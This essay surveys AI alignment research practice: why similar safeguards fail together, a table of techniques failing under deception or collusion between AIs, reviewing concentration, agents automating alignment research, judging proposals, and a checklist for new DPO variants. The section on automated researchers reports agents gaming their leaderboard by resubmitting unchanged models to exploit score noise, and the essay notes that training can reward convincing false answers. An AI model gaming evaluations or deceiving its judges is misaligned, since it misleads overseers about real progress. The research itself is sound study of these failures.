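### Why similar safeguards fail together

Developers usually plan to combine several safeguards, so that the others still work if one fails. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* why this may add little protection. If ten safeguards each fail with a probability of 0.1, and they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, that probability is 0.1.

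Real safeguards probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a safeguard fails in 10 percent of situations, including 8 percent where the cause would defeat every safeguard of its kind. Adding a near-copy reduces the combined failure rate to about 8 percent, and further copies cannot reduce it below that. Adding a different kind of safeguard that fails independently 20 percent of the time reduces the rate to 2 percent. In this example, the different kind is the better addition unless it fails more than 80 percent of the time.

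The preference losses DPO, IPO and KTO use different formulas, but all three can be used to train a model on the same human judgments. If people cannot tell a convincing false answer from a true one, any of the three can train the model to give the false answer.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. These are their verdicts on five of the techniques, leaving out cost:

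| Technique | Very high or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | fails | fails | safe | fails | fails | fails |
| RLHF with AI judges | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | fails | safe | fails | fails | fails | fails |
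| Representation engineering | safe | fails | safe | safe | safe | fails |

"Fails" means the technique might fail under that condition. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the activations for concepts such as honesty. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.

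The first three techniques require the fewest resources to use and share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They call their analysis exploratory, and it is not entirely consistent. They list another technique, iterated amplification, as free of deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

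In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) recommend using different kinds of methods to align a model and to check it, because a pipeline that uses similar ones may be "doomed to success". For example, if the same judge model supplies the training signal and grades the result, the judge's mistakes will look like improvements.

Funding different approaches means paying for methods that may currently work less well or cost more. Funders may also struggle to predict which methods will fail independently, so they could back a bad idea simply because it is unusual. Experiments can help by measuring how much the failures overlap. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 of 100 attacks. If their failures are independent, about one attack should get past both. If eight do, the safeguards are close to duplicates.

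### When prolific authors do most of the reviewing

Rules for peer review can reduce variety as well. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, each with a position on a two-dimensional map of topics. Five prolific scientists submit 20 papers per round on average, and the other 95 submit two. When the program draws reviewers for a paper, it favours scientists with related interests and gives someone who submitted $k$ papers the extra weight

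$$1 + \rho k$$

If $\rho$ is 0, submissions don't affect the weights, and the five prolific scientists have 5 percent of the total weight. If $\rho$ is 3, a typical prolific scientist has a weight of 61 and a typical scientist outside that group has a weight of 7, so the five have about 31 percent of the total.

Reviewers in the model give lower scores to papers far from their own interests, and the top-scoring quarter is accepted each round. Over 120 rounds, with 25 seeds for each setting, a higher $\rho$ made the accepted papers cluster more tightly around the interests of the prolific group.

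Lu and colleagues call this an "illustrative existence proof", and the result depends on their assumptions. In their model, a paper's distance from the reviewer's interests lowers its score 7.5 times as much as its distance from the author's own expertise, which is how the model measures quality. The five prolific scientists also start with nearly the same interests. If their interests varied more, the rule would probably narrow the field less. Those five write about a third of all the papers, so exempting them from reviewing would leave much more of it for everyone else. Some conferences limit the number of papers per author instead.

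### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents could soon write more papers than any human author. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial had about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

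Each benchmark score measured the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. A method that closes 90, 60 and 0 percent of the gaps has an average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero overall. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

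For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving general abilities.

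This does not show that agents have better ideas. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. If people and agents drew ideas from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest that people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPU, and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made little difference to their results.

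The agents' choices support the worry that research can narrow around a benchmark and a familiar literature. About 98 percent of the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own corrected answers, and 95 percent of those against power seeking used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues then ran two agents that could use only ideas a judge model rated as novel. These agents scored as well or better on the benchmark. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so the earlier agents had overlooked something useful in at least one case.

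Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent exploited noise in the scores by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better result. In its reasoning, one agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The task suited the agents because success was measured with benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that people have to judge, where an agent's mistakes can go unnoticed. Some failures may also appear only after days of autonomous work, so researchers could not study them by running hundreds of 30-minute trials.

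### Judging proposals

Without a benchmark, someone has to judge which proposals are worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a Claude model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

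Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

People also find such judgments hard. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 percent before the discussions, and the 77 percent figure applies to the clear cases that remained after filtering. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

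Larger tests of judgment need a source of labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reviewers' soundness scores for 1,099 proposals based on ICLR submissions, but such scores partly reflect the randomness of peer review.

### Cheap ideas and cheap tests

If agents can write proposals with little effort and nobody can tell which are good, the number of variants could grow very quickly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with human papers published in 2026. The AI proposals often had the same tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know the source rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Such proposals could easily mislead a hurried reviewer.

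Testing that takes little time or compute can counteract this. Suppose agents produce 1,000 variants, of which 50 are real improvements. A weak judge who accepts 60 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the others will pass 410, of which 7 percent are good. Testing all 1,000 in experiments with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate will instead pass about 88, of which 46 percent are good. Retesting those 88 with new seeds leaves about 34, of which 93 percent are good.

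The second experiment removes variants that did well by chance, but not those that exploit a flaw in the benchmark, because they will pass every time. Automated testing is therefore most useful for methods whose success can be measured directly, such as most preference losses, and least useful where researchers have only a doubtful proxy.

### A checklist for a new preference loss

Suppose a team has invented a variant of DPO and wants to know whether it deserves a paper, an entry in a shared benchmark, or neither. The team cares only about accuracy gains of at least 2 points, and the difference in accuracy between the variant and DPO has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds.

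| Check | Training runs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is not an old one with different settings | 0 | Neither |
| It beats DPO after equal tuning | 52 | Benchmark line |
| The gain comes from the new part | 26 | Benchmark line |
| It also helps a larger model and on other data | 104 | Usually a benchmark line |
| Another team gets the same result | 20 | Benchmark line |

A team can first use algebra to check whether its new loss is equivalent to an existing one. For example, replacing DPO's $\log(1 + e^{-x})$ with $\log(1 + e^{-2x})$ only doubles $\beta$, so the team needs no further checks.

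For the second check, the team tries four learning rates and four values of $\beta$ for each loss, or 32 runs in total, and picks each loss's best setting on problems it will not use in the final test. It then trains both losses with ten new seeds. Krishnamachari's rule gives eight seeds, but a t-test with so few runs needs about ten. If the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within 2 points of zero, the team can treat the losses as equal. If it includes both zero and gains above 2 points, the result is inconclusive. Both results belong in the benchmark, so the next team does not have to start again.

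In the third check, the team removes the new part of the method, tunes what is left with 16 runs and trains it with ten seeds. ORPO might have failed this check in Li's comparison, where supervised fine-tuning alone scored slightly higher. In the fourth, the team repeats the whole second check twice, because good settings often do not carry over to another model size or data set. A loss that helps only large models could still deserve a paper if the team can show at what size the gain begins. In the last check, another team repeats the ten-seed comparison.

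All five checks take 202 runs, but testing would end after 52 or fewer for many variants. If the team also claims that its loss function makes models safer, the other team should design attacks on models trained with it. Showing that a model fails less than 0.1 percent of the time under one kind of attack would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, but no extra training.

The checklist is for claims that a loss works better. A proof that several losses are equivalent would not pass the second check, but it could deserve a paper because it saves other researchers from running experiments to compare them.
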